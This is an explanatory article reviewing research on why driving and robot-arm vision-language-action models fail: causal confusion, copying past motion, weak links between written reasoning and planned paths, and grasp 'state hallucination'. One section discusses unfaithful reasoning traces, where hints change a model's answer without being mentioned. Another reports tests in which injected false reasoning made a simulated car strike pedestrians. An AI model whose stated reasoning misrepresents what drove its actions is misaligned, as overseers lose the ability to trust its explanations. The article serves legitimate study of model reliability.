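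The dashboard network treats an effect of braking as a cause, so researchers call the problem causal confusion. The main sign is that extra information improves predictions of recordings but makes the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues reprint as evidence an earlier comparison in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't, but it averaged about 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. The results varied a lot between runs.

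*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this failure called the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car is almost always still stationary a moment later. A network that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and then never set off when the light turns green. As the researchers increased the training set from 2 to 100 hours, a larger share of simulated runs failed because the car did not move, presumably because the extra hours mostly repeated the same pattern. Also training the network to estimate speed from the image reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

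A year later, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a policy will learn to repeat its last action if the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its inputs. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and then accelerates. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts every action correctly except the one when the light changes. If that policy controls the car, the car never moves. In six simulated control tasks, Wen and colleagues found that the trained policies' actions were easier to predict from their own earlier actions than the expert's were from the expert's earlier actions, and that more repetitive policies tended to perform worse. One simulated walker kept its knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over.

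Alpamayo appears to meet both conditions, because people usually change speed gradually and the model receives the car's recent positions directly. The copycat account therefore predicts that a moving car will tend to keep moving, which is the reverse of the inertia problem. It also predicts that the model will still do well on recordings.

### Does copying explain more than hallucination does?

A path through an obstacle in plain view is an action hallucination, but calling it that does little to predict when the error will happen. The birthday argument of Kalai and colleagues doesn't apply, because the cameras show the obstacle. Their broader result about sorting valid outputs from errors could still apply to paths, because recognising an obstacle is easier than recognising a safe path around it, but it gives no reason to expect the planned distance to follow the car's speed. The copycat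 account gives such a reason, and it also explains the good results on recordings.

Language models can copy too, and they also learn by imitating recorded sequences. Cummings argued that chatbots and cars both give heavy weight to the most recent words or actions. That part of her comparison fits this case better than the part about made-up facts.

Nobody has shown that copying caused Alpamayo's failure. Removing the ego history from a finished model shows that the model relies on it. To show that this reliance prevents braking, researchers would have to train matching versions with and without the ego history and test both on obstacles. Cercola and colleagues briefly tested VaVAM, a model that receives video but no explicit speed, and it collided in the same closed-loop scenes at the same rate as Alpamayo. VaVAM could infer its speed from the video, which would satisfy the condition in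 Wen and colleagues' account, but the result makes it doubtful that withholding the speed would be enough to prevent the collisions. A third model, Senna, selected a slow or stop action in 12% of cases whether or not a stopped vehicle was ahead, even though its output often described the vehicle. These models differ in so many ways that the researchers don't claim a common cause.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributed such failures to feedback instead of causal confusion. In feedback, a policy's small errors lead it into situations absent from its training. This can't be the whole explanation for Alpamayo, because the failure already appears in a single plan, before errors can build up. The same paper describes this family of failures as unsolved, whichever name is used, and says that each instance so far has needed its own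 fix.

Rarity is harder to rule out. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument, a model should learn little from situations that seldom occur, such as approaching a stationary obstacle at speed. An experiment by Theodoridis and colleagues suggests how rarity and copying are related. They retrained only ReCogDrive's path generator on about 11,700 edited scenes in which the right response was to brake, mixed with equal numbers of ordinary scenes and scenes where the inserted object stood harmlessly beside the route. Having an obstacle in view increased the share of safe paths by 0.5 percentage points before the retraining and by 41.4 points afterwards. The benchmark score barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0.

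ReCogDrive also began to brake for animals, which had not appeared in the edited training scenes. In real images of a stationary vehicle ahead, where the researchers altered only the reported speed, the share of safe paths rose from 7% to 54%. The model still received its own speed as an input. It had lacked examples in which keeping that speed was wrong, and when training data contains almost no such examples, copying the current speed is usually right. This may also be why Codevilla and colleagues' additional hours of ordinary driving didn't help, while a fairly small set of emergencies did.

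Alpamayo's design may also help explain the failure. In the first version, NVIDIA trained the vision-language model to write paths as tokens, and reinforcement learning adjusted those tokens. But the action expert produces the path for the car, and NVIDIA blocked its training corrections from reaching the vision-language model. If Alpamayo-1.5 keeps this arrangement, the penalty for collisions may affect the final path only indirectly. The consistency reward also checked the type of manoeuvre, so a path that slowed too little might still have passed. Neither paper tests these explanations. If they are right, the failure arises partly in the hand-off between the vision-language model and the action expert, even though people usually describe the whole model as end-to-end.

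Modular systems can also detect an obstacle and fail to brake. Uber's car detected the pedestrian in Tempe but didn't brake in time, partly because of a hand-written rule that had nothing to do with copying. Codevilla and colleagues point out that a system with an explicit entry for the traffic light should not suffer from the inertia problem. But in their 2019 tests in heavy traffic in an unfamiliar town, two designs that were more modular completed only 10% and 14% of their runs, compared with 24% for their end-to-end network. They attribute this kind of weakness to missed detections and to hazards that nobody had thought to include.

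### Forcing the obstacle into the path

To find out whether Alpamayo's action expert could produce a braking path at all, Cercola and colleagues changed how it generates paths without changing any of its weights. Flow matching moves a rough path x towards a finished one in steps. They added a term to each step:

x(next) = x + Δt · v(x) − η · ∇E(x)

Here v(x) is the model's usual adjustment and Δt is the step size. E(x) is a penalty that grows as the path extends past a safe stopping point. Subtracting its slope, ∇E(x), pushes the path back towards that point, and η sets how strongly. To calculate the stopping point, the researchers take the distance to the obstacle's centre and subtract half the obstacle's length, the length of the car in front of its rear axle, and a safety margin.

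With the obstacle's exact position, this guidance cut intrusions from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first six CARLA sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new sites. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, contacts fell from 13 to zero. The action expert can therefore brake properly when guided, so inability does not explain its failure to brake. The guidance added 3.8 milliseconds to the 2.3 seconds that the full model needed for each plan.

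These results come from a system that was given the obstacle's position and applied the constraint constantly. It was also very cautious, with a median clearance of 18 metres in the closed-loop runs. On the 273 real scenes, the planned distance now followed the distance to the object instead of the car's speed, which Cercola and colleagues present as evidence that they had restored the missing link. But since most of those objects were parked at the kerb, the guided car would presumably have stopped behind many vehicles it could have driven past.

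A usable repair has to find the obstacle and decide when to act. The researchers tried to do both using Alpamayo's visual representation. At the new CARLA sites, a simple readout reduced intrusions from 65.0% to 28.6%, and one that retained positions in the image reduced them to 11.7%, without shortening the paths on clear roads. So the representation contains most of the information the repair needs, at least in CARLA.

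The readouts fitted in CARLA could no longer tell hazards from clear scenes in AlpaSim's more realistic images. Refitting improved them, but they were still better at separating vehicles from empty road than stopped vehicles from moving ones. A car that used the readouts to trigger braking might therefore brake for ordinary traffic ahead, replacing missed obstacles with phantom braking. Alpamayo's traces also often confused stopped vehicles with moving ones in Theodoridis and colleagues' test. Adding the traces as a second trigger helped little, catching 0.9 percentage points more hazards than the best visual readout but raising 16.7 points more false alarms.

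### A second system with its own perception

NVIDIA describes its published Alpamayo models, including Alpamayo-1.5, as "cloud-side teacher models", which developers use to train smaller versions for vehicles. It does not propose that Alpamayo-1.5 drive a car by itself. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with the smaller versions around the end of 2026 or early 2027. These versions may keep the weak response to obstacles or lose it, depending on what else their developers train them on.

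In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end software with a separate, safety-certified system for perception and planning. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, calls this system a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a policy and safety evaluator among the parts, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. This evaluator sounds like the component that Pitale and colleagues placed after the planner.

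Guidance and a parallel stack both let a detected obstacle trigger braking regardless of how the network weighs its inputs. Guidance acts while the path is still being generated, so the action expert can fit the rest of the manoeuvre around the constraint. But when guidance relies on Alpamayo's own representation, it can't correct for an obstacle missing from that representation. A parallel stack with its own perception could still detect the obstacle. If it measures speed accurately, it could also correct for a network that mistakes a stopped car for a moving one.

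Classical perception can also offer some guarantees. *Perception Simplex (2022)* describes an academic safety layer that detects obstacles with lidar and a conventional algorithm. The paper calculates how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to always detect it at a given distance. The analysis doesn't cover how to reduce false alarms, though, and a second stack that brakes too readily would bring back phantom braking.

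No published test appears to cover NVIDIA's two stacks together on the scenes where Alpamayo fails. The nearest evidence is that Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessment programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. Euro NCAP's tests include automatic emergency braking, so the award is some reason to think the whole car brakes well for obstacles, but it doesn't show which stack did the braking.

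## Whether a driving model's answers predict how it drives

Some driving models can answer written questions about a scene as well as plan a path through it. If the models that answered best also drove best, a cheap written test could replace much of the expensive test driving, and the comparison with language models would pass the forecast check. Alpamayo-1.5 often described a pedestrian in its reasoning trace and then planned a path that didn't slow enough, which gives some reason to doubt that answers predict driving. But it is only one model, and a useful forecast has to work across many.

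### Thirteen models take a written test

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of models' answers with their driving in *CausalDriveBench*. They tested ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models of similar size on 7,285 causal questions about recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Suppose a car is approaching a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and another car parked on the right. The light is "active" because it is the reason the car is going ahead. The pedestrian is "dormant" because she isn't affecting the car now but would if she stepped into the road. The parked car is a "distractor" because it is clearly visible but couldn't plausibly change what the moving car does.

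An object is active if the car's speed, acceleration or heading would be different had the object been absent for the past two seconds. It is dormant if it isn't active but one physically possible change within half a second would make it active. Any other visible object is a distractor. A question might ask whether removing a parked car would change anything, or whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. For 1,000 of the questions, the dataset also includes the path the car should take under the changed conditions. A language model drafted the labels and people reviewed every scene, correcting 46% of them. A later audit found three errors in 365 questions.

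The best model, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly. Random guessing would score 45.8%, and four of the driving models did worse than that.

OmniDrive got only 24.1% of the questions right, even though five-sixths of them are yes-or-no. A poor grasp of traffic probably doesn't fully explain a score that low. The researchers counted every answer their software couldn't read as wrong. They attribute Orion's score of zero on the multiple-choice questions to unreadable answers, since it got 68.7% of the yes-or-no questions right. Some of these models may therefore score low mainly because they no longer answer in the required format.

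Four of the driving models can be compared with the general model they came from. Path error here is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds.

| General model | Driving model | Questions right | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenREAD | 66.0% → 63.8% | 3.68 m → 3.97 m |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | UniDrive-VLA | 66.0% → 54.9% | 3.68 m → 0.68 m |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | ReCogDrive | 62.9% → 54.3% | 7.71 m → 1.19 m |
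| Cosmos-Reason-2 | Alpamayo-1.5 | 70.6% → 36.9% | 1.79 m → 1.31 m |

Training for driving lowered scores on the questions by 2 to 34 percentage points but improved the paths in three of the four pairs. In those three pairs, the model that scored higher on the questions had the worse paths. The pairs aren't perfectly matched, because ReCogDrive was built on an earlier release of InternVL than the one tested.

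Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo lost so much because NVIDIA rewarded agreement between its reasoning and its paths, which ties what it writes to ordinary driving. OpenREAD, which lost least, was rewarded for correct answers regardless of the path it planned. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis based on three models. Another possible explanation is that NVIDIA had no reason to keep Alpamayo good at yes-or-no questions.

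### How little thirteen models can show

Across all 13 models, the correlation between question accuracy and path error was −0.1, so better answers were only weakly associated with smaller errors. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are "statistically decoupled".

Thirteen models are too few to support that conclusion. With 13 points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the usual threshold. With only the ten driving models, it would have to be stronger than about 0.63, and the correlation in their published scores is −0.19. For all 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.62 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with good answers predicting good driving fairly well, not predicting it at all, or predicting worse driving. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation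 of 0.5. Several of these 13 also share a parent model, so they provide less information than 13 unrelated models would.

The question scores are also noisy, for the reasons above, and noise tends to hide a real relationship. The path error comes from an open-loop test, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that good answers predict good driving.

The alternative paths may be better evidence, because they test whether a model can act on a change it has just answered a question about. Most models barely changed their paths. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and ReCogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, with a sensible change in 48.7%. However, the test described each change only in words, while the images and the ego history still showed the original scene. If a planner is told the light is red while its cameras show green, it isn't obvious that it should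 follow the text over the cameras.

### Good answers without the pictures

A model may score well on questions about driving scenes without using the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests 12 vision-language models on such questions. The images are clean, completely black, or degraded in one of 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or a failed camera.

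GPT-4o identified how an object was moving 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, while random guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Its score on open questions about planning fell only from 75.8 to 73.2. The wording of the questions helps explain this, because each one gives the camera and the object's position in the picture, which is often enough for a good guess. The source data were also unbalanced. "Going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement until the researchers rebalanced them. LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" whatever the images showed.

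Unlike some other models, the larger version of Qwen2-VL did much worse without images, falling from 60.0% to 23.5%. This is reassuring, since a model that relies on images should do badly without them. Damaged images reduced people's accuracy considerably but hardly affected most of the models.

A model that describes the movement of an object in a black image is hallucinating in the ordinary sense. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, accuracy fell for most models, and some replied that they couldn't tell from such a poor image. The models could apparently detect the problem to some extent but seldom reported it unless the question mentioned it. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests which give no credit for admitting ignorance encourage guessing. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but a question that reveals its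 own answer would mislead testers about a newer model too.

Even an accurate count of hallucinations might not predict much about how a model drives, because some hallucinations don't matter for driving. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to describe 500 images recorded by Waymo's cars. People judged 99.6% of GPT-4o's sentences correct, compared with 85.6% of LLaVA's. LLaVA kept adding fire hydrants and parking meters that weren't there. A single error rate for descriptions counts an invented parking meter on the pavement the same as an overlooked cyclist, even though the parking meter would seldom change a car's path and overlooking the cyclist could be fatal.

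### Good paths without the pictures

Path scores have a similar weakness. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. Each scene has images, a written explanation, the human driver's path, and text they call the "priors", which gives the car's current and past motion and its route. They trained copies of one model with different parts of this data left out. The scores below are out of 100, from closed-loop tests over three seconds.

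| What the model used | Score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images and priors | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Priors only | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images, reasoning, and priors without the ego history | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasoning | 79.2 | 6.58% |

The model without images or reasoning did about as well as the full model. Song and colleagues therefore propose the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", which holds that training produces reasoning as a by-product, while the path comes mostly from the priors. When they replaced the decision in the full model's reasoning trace with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2.

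They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the text and images contributes as the model writes. While the model was writing the path, its last layer gave 27% of its attention to the priors, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because attention is a rough guide to what influences an output, and 19% would be a substantial share for reasoning that plays no part in producing the path.

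A car that can't see the road would be unsafe to drive, so its score of 92.5 mainly shows that the test is easy. The other road users in the simulation repeat their recorded movements without reacting, and most cars can safely continue as they were for three seconds. If seeing the road doesn't improve the score, we shouldn't expect reasoning about the road to improve it much either. For much the same reason, tests on recordings didn't reveal Alpamayo's failure to brake.

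Song and colleagues therefore offer a diagnostic that needs no retraining and doesn't depend on the score. They leave the images alone and add a small false sideways velocity to the text, equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed v. A model that took this number at face value would plan to end up a distance δ·v·T to one side after T seconds. The diagnostic divides the actual shift in the endpoint by that distance:

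ratio = |shift in endpoint| / (δ · v · T)

A model that used the images to correct the error should score near zero, and a model that relied only on the text should score about one. With δ at 0.1, a model trained further with reinforcement learning scored 2.17, and its endpoint moved by 5.9 metres on average. GPT-4o, which had no driving training, scored 1.35. Some reliance on the speed data is reasonable, since a car normally measures its own motion better than anyone could estimate it from images. But a ratio of two is hard to defend, because it means the path moved twice as far as the false reading could justify.

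Another version of the experiment mirrored the sideways part of the ego history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every inspected sample, the model then planned to go right while its reasoning still supported going left. The model was continuing the car's past movement, much like the copycat policies that Wen and colleagues described in 2020.

### Changing the reasoning to see if the path moves

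A path can move by a metre without gaining or losing points, so average scores can miss substantial changes in driving. A more informative test keeps the scene fixed, changes only the written reasoning and measures how far the path moves. Three groups have run this test on Alpamayo-1.5, and their results differ.

Chembu and colleagues tested four models on a single scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light. They replaced the models' reasoning with five contradictory versions: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. Alpamayo's path hardly changed, even when they also hid the images and the ego history. OpenREAD's path began to respond to the replaced reasoning once they hid the images. One scene is a very small sample, however.

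Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how editing the Alpamayo models' reasoning changed their paths on 349 recorded drives. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they compared each edit with a paraphrase of the same text. Rewriting the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than the paraphrase did, and its endpoint by 2.1 metres more. That is about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, so the reasoning had some influence, but much less than the images.

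Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with dots had nearly five times the effect of changing its meaning.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found the strongest effect in *VLADriveBench*, using closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning at every step with a description of a pedestrian ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 14.9 metres less than it otherwise would have. When the text described a stopped car instead, the difference was 20.1 metres. Inserting the model's own reasoning in the same way caused no braking, so the method itself wasn't responsible.

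They then placed real obstacles on the simulated road, where the car's top speed was 8.5 m/s (19 mph), and inserted text describing the road as clear. With its own reasoning, Alpamayo had stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped when a stationary car filled the lane.

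On another empty road, Alpamayo's reasoning described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to showing a chatbot's failure on the road, because the model made plausible false statements and replacing them fixed the driving.

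Alpamayo had learned from real images, so CARLA's simulated ones were unfamiliar to it. Nguyen and colleagues think this made it rely less on the images and more on the text than usual, so they treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. This would explain why the effect was smaller on Manalu and colleagues' real recordings, but not why the text had no effect in Chembu and colleagues' scene even with the images hidden, when it should have mattered most.

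### Agreement is not influence

Checking whether a car's driving matches the model's text can be a misleading test of the model's reasoning, because the model may produce both the text and the path from the same images without either affecting the other.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, ORION's stated intentions matched its changes of speed more often than Alpamayo's did. But when they shuffled the words of a piece of reasoning that had made ORION slow down, turning it into nonsense, the car slowed just as much. Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. In 187 of 202 scenes, AutoVLA's path ended on the side that its reasoning announced, yet reversing the meaning of its reasoning usually moved the path very little. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which may shape both its reasoning and its path.

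Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its path responds to changes in the text, but the path ended on the side described in the text in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The measurement may exaggerate the mismatch, because the text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, while Manalu and colleagues judged the direction by where the path ended. By then the car could have moved back to the middle of its lane or followed a bend the other way.

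Some driving models are designed so that the path does not explicitly depend on the generated text, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in such models. For other models, a program could compare the text with the path while the car is moving, an approach that *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) investigates. Such a program could detect when the text describes a stop but the car keeps going. However, a match between text and path would not establish why the car acted as it did.

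A modular system's log, like the one from Uber's car in Tempe, contains the data that the planner used. A driving model's reasoning trace is easier to read, but it may not have influenced the decision.

### Language models leave out their reasons too

Researchers call a language model's reasoning trace unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A common test is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how the hint can shift a model's answers even when the model's reasoning never mentions it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that reasoning is faithful when the information that decides the answer passes from the prompt through the reasoning, and unfaithful when that information passes directly from the prompt to the answer.

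Song and colleagues' models fit this description well if the ego history is treated as the hint and the path as the answer. The symptom is the same, and the cause is also the same at this general level. Alpamayo's separate action expert, which an ordinary language model lacks, is another possible cause.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so language models have no single faithfulness rate that could be applied to cars.

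Language models' reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task well, according to studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). This finding may help predict what driving models do. Planning three seconds of ordinary driving from a known speed needs hardly any reasoning, so using what the model has written would improve the plan little. The finding suggests that reasoning would have more influence in complicated scenes, where carrying on at the current speed is wrong. A fairly simple test would be to compare how much the reasoning affects the same model's driving in easy and difficult scenes.

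### Training the reasoning and the path to agree

NVIDIA's work on Alpamayo is the best evidence that reasoning can help a car drive. For *Alpamayo-R1*, people and language models wrote explanations for the manoeuvres in recorded drives. In most cases, they started from a moment about half a second before the driver began to react and had to find the causes in the two seconds before that moment. This rule was meant to prevent causal confusion by stopping explanations from citing anything that happened after the decision. NVIDIA reports that models trained on these explanations did significantly better than those trained without them.

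Even so, the car may not use its explanation when it drives. Learning to write about pedestrians could improve the path even if the car ignores what it writes, much as Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz expected of their network's second head. One test would be to train a model on explanations and then garble them while it drives. If it drove just as well, the benefit would have come from the training.

Training seems able to strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its driving. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, reasoning had three to five times more influence on driving in Alpamayo-1.5 than in the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which had not gone through the reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the two. Manalu and colleagues similarly found that the earlier model responded clearly to only one of three ways of changing the decision, while Alpamayo-1.5 responded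 to all three. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference, because Nguyen and colleagues report that the newer model also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data.

Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and found no such improvement. But they rewarded only accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct format, so a model could earn all three rewards even if its path didn't match its written reasoning.

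A stronger connection between a model's text and its driving can make errors in the text more dangerous, as the collisions with pedestrians in Nguyen and colleagues' tests illustrate. When the text has little influence on the car's path, hallucinations are mostly harmless, and testing the model's answers is a poor way to predict its driving. If developers succeed in making cars act on their reasoning, false statements will cause more crashes, which is partly why written tests should become more useful for predicting them.

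## Robot arms that carry on after a missed grasp

When a robot arm's gripper closes on nothing, the VLA controlling it should open the gripper and try again. Some VLAs instead lift the empty gripper, carry it to the destination and open it there. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this state hallucination, because the arm moves as if it were in a physical state that it never reached.

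They tested two publicly released VLAs on pick-and-place tasks. OpenVLA outputs its movements as tokens, while π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates them by flow matching, as Alpamayo's action expert does.

### One failed run, step by step

In one of the simulated tasks, the arm has to put a bowl on a stove. Suppose the gripper comes down slightly to one side of the bowl and closes without touching it. Lee and colleagues count this as a grasp hallucination. If the gripper then stays closed and moves towards the stove while the bowl is still on the table, that is a transport hallucination. If it opens over the stove with nothing in it, that is a place hallucination.

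They exclude misses in which the gripper touches the bowl, for example if it knocks the bowl aside or the bowl slips out, but carrying on afterwards still counts as a transport hallucination. The exclusion only roughly separates a clumsy grasp from action on a false state, because a gripper that came down a few millimetres further from the bowl would touch nothing and count as hallucinating, although its aim was only slightly worse.

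OpenVLA hallucinated at least once in 70% of its runs on three tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters familiar scenes, in this case their lighting and background. π0.5 did so in 40% of its runs on six tasks in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa. The tasks differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. The samples were also small. The published percentages fit 50 runs for OpenVLA and 105 for π0.5, and with 50 runs, OpenVLA's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

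Most failed runs contained a hallucination. OpenVLA failed in 74.0% of its runs, and 81% of those failures contained a hallucination (60.0% of all runs). π0.5 failed in 58.1% of its runs, and 64% of those failures contained one (37.1% of all runs). The hallucinations may not have caused all of these failures, since some of the runs might have failed anyway. Other runs succeeded despite a hallucination. In 10% of OpenVLA's runs, the arm closed on nothing at some point but still finished the task.

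Many of these hallucinations were just misses. A gripper that closes in the wrong place may only mean that the policy misjudged a distance. Carrying on towards the destination without the object best fits the name "hallucination", and this was common in OpenVLA but fairly rare in π0.5. Every OpenVLA run with a hallucination included a gripper closing on nothing, but the arm carried on without the object in only 38% of runs. For π0.5, the gripper closed on nothing in 39.0% of runs and the arm carried on in 7.6%.

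### What changes inside the network

Lee and colleagues looked at the policy's attention just before events such as the grasp. In successful runs without a hallucination, attention concentrated on the gripper and the target object. In failed runs with a hallucination, more of it went to the background. They illustrate this with representative images, which don't show how consistent the difference is.

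Their other evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a policy holds a long list of numbers for every small patch of the image. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a layer has to represent far more things than it has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate the mixture. It learns a set of "features", each a fixed pattern across the list, and must rebuild every list from only a few of them. Because so few are active at once, researchers can often match a feature to something recognisable, such as a closing gripper.

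The autoencoder here had 4,096 features, with at most 100 active for any patch. The researchers measured how active each feature was in a region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, and recorded its peak during each run. They then scored it:

score = HF − ½(CS + NF)

HF is the feature's average peak in failed runs with a hallucination, CS is its average in clean successes, and NF is its average in failures without a hallucination. A high score means the feature is unusually active when the arm hallucinates, not just when a run fails. Across different tasks and scenes, some features stayed weak in clean successes but rose sharply around hallucinations.

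It is less clear what these features represent. A feature that rises as the gripper closes on nothing could be part of a false "object held" state. It could also accurately record that the gripper is empty but have too little influence on the next movement, much like the obstacles that Alpamayo represented but didn't brake for. The scores can't distinguish these two possibilities, but a classifier might, if it used the policy's internal activity during failed runs to tell a full gripper from an empty one. It would have a fair chance of success, since earlier work cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) could read information such as object positions from most of OpenVLA's layers with over 90% accuracy.

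### Suppressing the features

Lee and colleagues then retrained the policies to use these features less. They selected the five combinations of feature and image region most closely tied to hallucination, using an extended score equal to 2.5 × HF − 1.5 × CS − NF, which lowers the rank of features that also help successful runs. They also selected five combinations tied to clean success. Training on examples from both kinds of run weakened the first five combinations and strengthened the other five. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the finished policy doesn't need the autoencoder.

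| Share of simulated runs | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70.0% → 44.0% | 40.0% → 22.9% |
| Carried on without the object | 38.0% → 20.0% | 7.6% → 3.8% |
| Failed, with a hallucination | 60.0% → 38.0% | 37.1% → 21.0% |
| Failed, without a hallucination | 14.0% → 4.0% | 21.0% → 24.7% |
| Succeeded | 26.0% → 58.0% | 41.9% → 54.3% |

OpenVLA's success rate rose by 32 points, but its failures with a hallucination fell by only 22 points. The retraining must have improved something else, perhaps how the policy handles unusual lighting. For π0.5, failures without a hallucination became slightly more common, so in some runs the retraining may have removed the hallucination without preventing the failure.

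Most of the improvement seems to come from suppression. The full method reduced the average hallucination rate from 55.0% for the original policies to 33.5%, and without strengthening the success features, the rate was 36.8%. Suppressing five randomly chosen features would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the improvement depends on finding the right ones.

In 50 runs on a real Franka arm across both models, clean successes rose by an average of 20 percentage points and failures with a hallucination fell by 22.

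The retraining also does some damage. On average, 11% of the tasks and individual movements that had gone well before it no longer did afterwards. That may be acceptable for a policy that fails most of the time, but not for one that already works reliably. The tests covered only picking up and placing objects, so they don't show what happens to other skills, such as opening a drawer. A cruder method, which trained the policies not to repeat whatever they had done in the hallucinating runs, did far more damage, reducing OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to 4.8%.

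### When expectation outweighs the image

Vision-language models have a related failure called object hallucination, in which they describe something that isn't in the picture. In an example from *HalLoc* (2025), a model shown a photograph of a lemon next to an aubergine may call the lemon purple, because "purple" and "aubergine" often go together.

The model may have the right information when it does this. *NoLan* (2026) found that when the model LLaVA was wrong about whether an object was in an image, the part that processes images had generally detected correctly whether the object was there, but the answer followed what its language model tends to output. *DO-Bench* (2026) made the text accompanying an image more suggestive without changing the image. Many open models then denied more objects that were plainly visible, and several reported more objects that were typical of the scene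 but absent. Closed commercial models were less easily misled. *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's own output can also mislead it, because a false object can gain support inside the model by following naturally from the text written so far.

Robot policies learn from recordings in which people almost always succeed, so a closed gripper rising from the table nearly always holds something. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the policy therefore learns to judge its progress from the position of the arm. If the arm is where it would normally be when placing an object, the policy carries on with the placing motion, even though the object is still on the table. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same cause and adds that the recordings contain few second attempts. This mistake resembles the causal confusion that de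 Haan and colleagues described in driving.

On this account, the arm's position is to the robot like the text a chatbot has already written. Both are normally reliable signs of what has happened so far, but become misleading after the first mistake. Withholding the joint readings wouldn't necessarily help, because the cameras also show where the arm is.

The causes therefore match at a general level, since in both cases a learned expectation outweighs the image. But a vision-language model learns to associate purple with aubergines from a huge body of text and captioned images, while a robot policy learns to associate a raised gripper with a held bowl from a fairly small set of demonstrations. Better language training wouldn't supply the examples of failed grasps that the demonstrations lack.

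The evidence about the robot is also weaker. Peng and colleagues present their explanation only as a possibility. Zhao and colleagues tried to break the link between the arm's position and its progress through a task by moving the arm at random between steps and training the policy on the return movements. They report significantly better results, but their complete system also had special skills for resetting toppled objects and a multimodal language model that monitored the task. Its overall improvement therefore doesn't show how much the arm's position mattered.

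None of these studies measured object hallucination and state hallucination in the same model, so they offer nothing for the forecast check.

### Is the arm replaying a recording?

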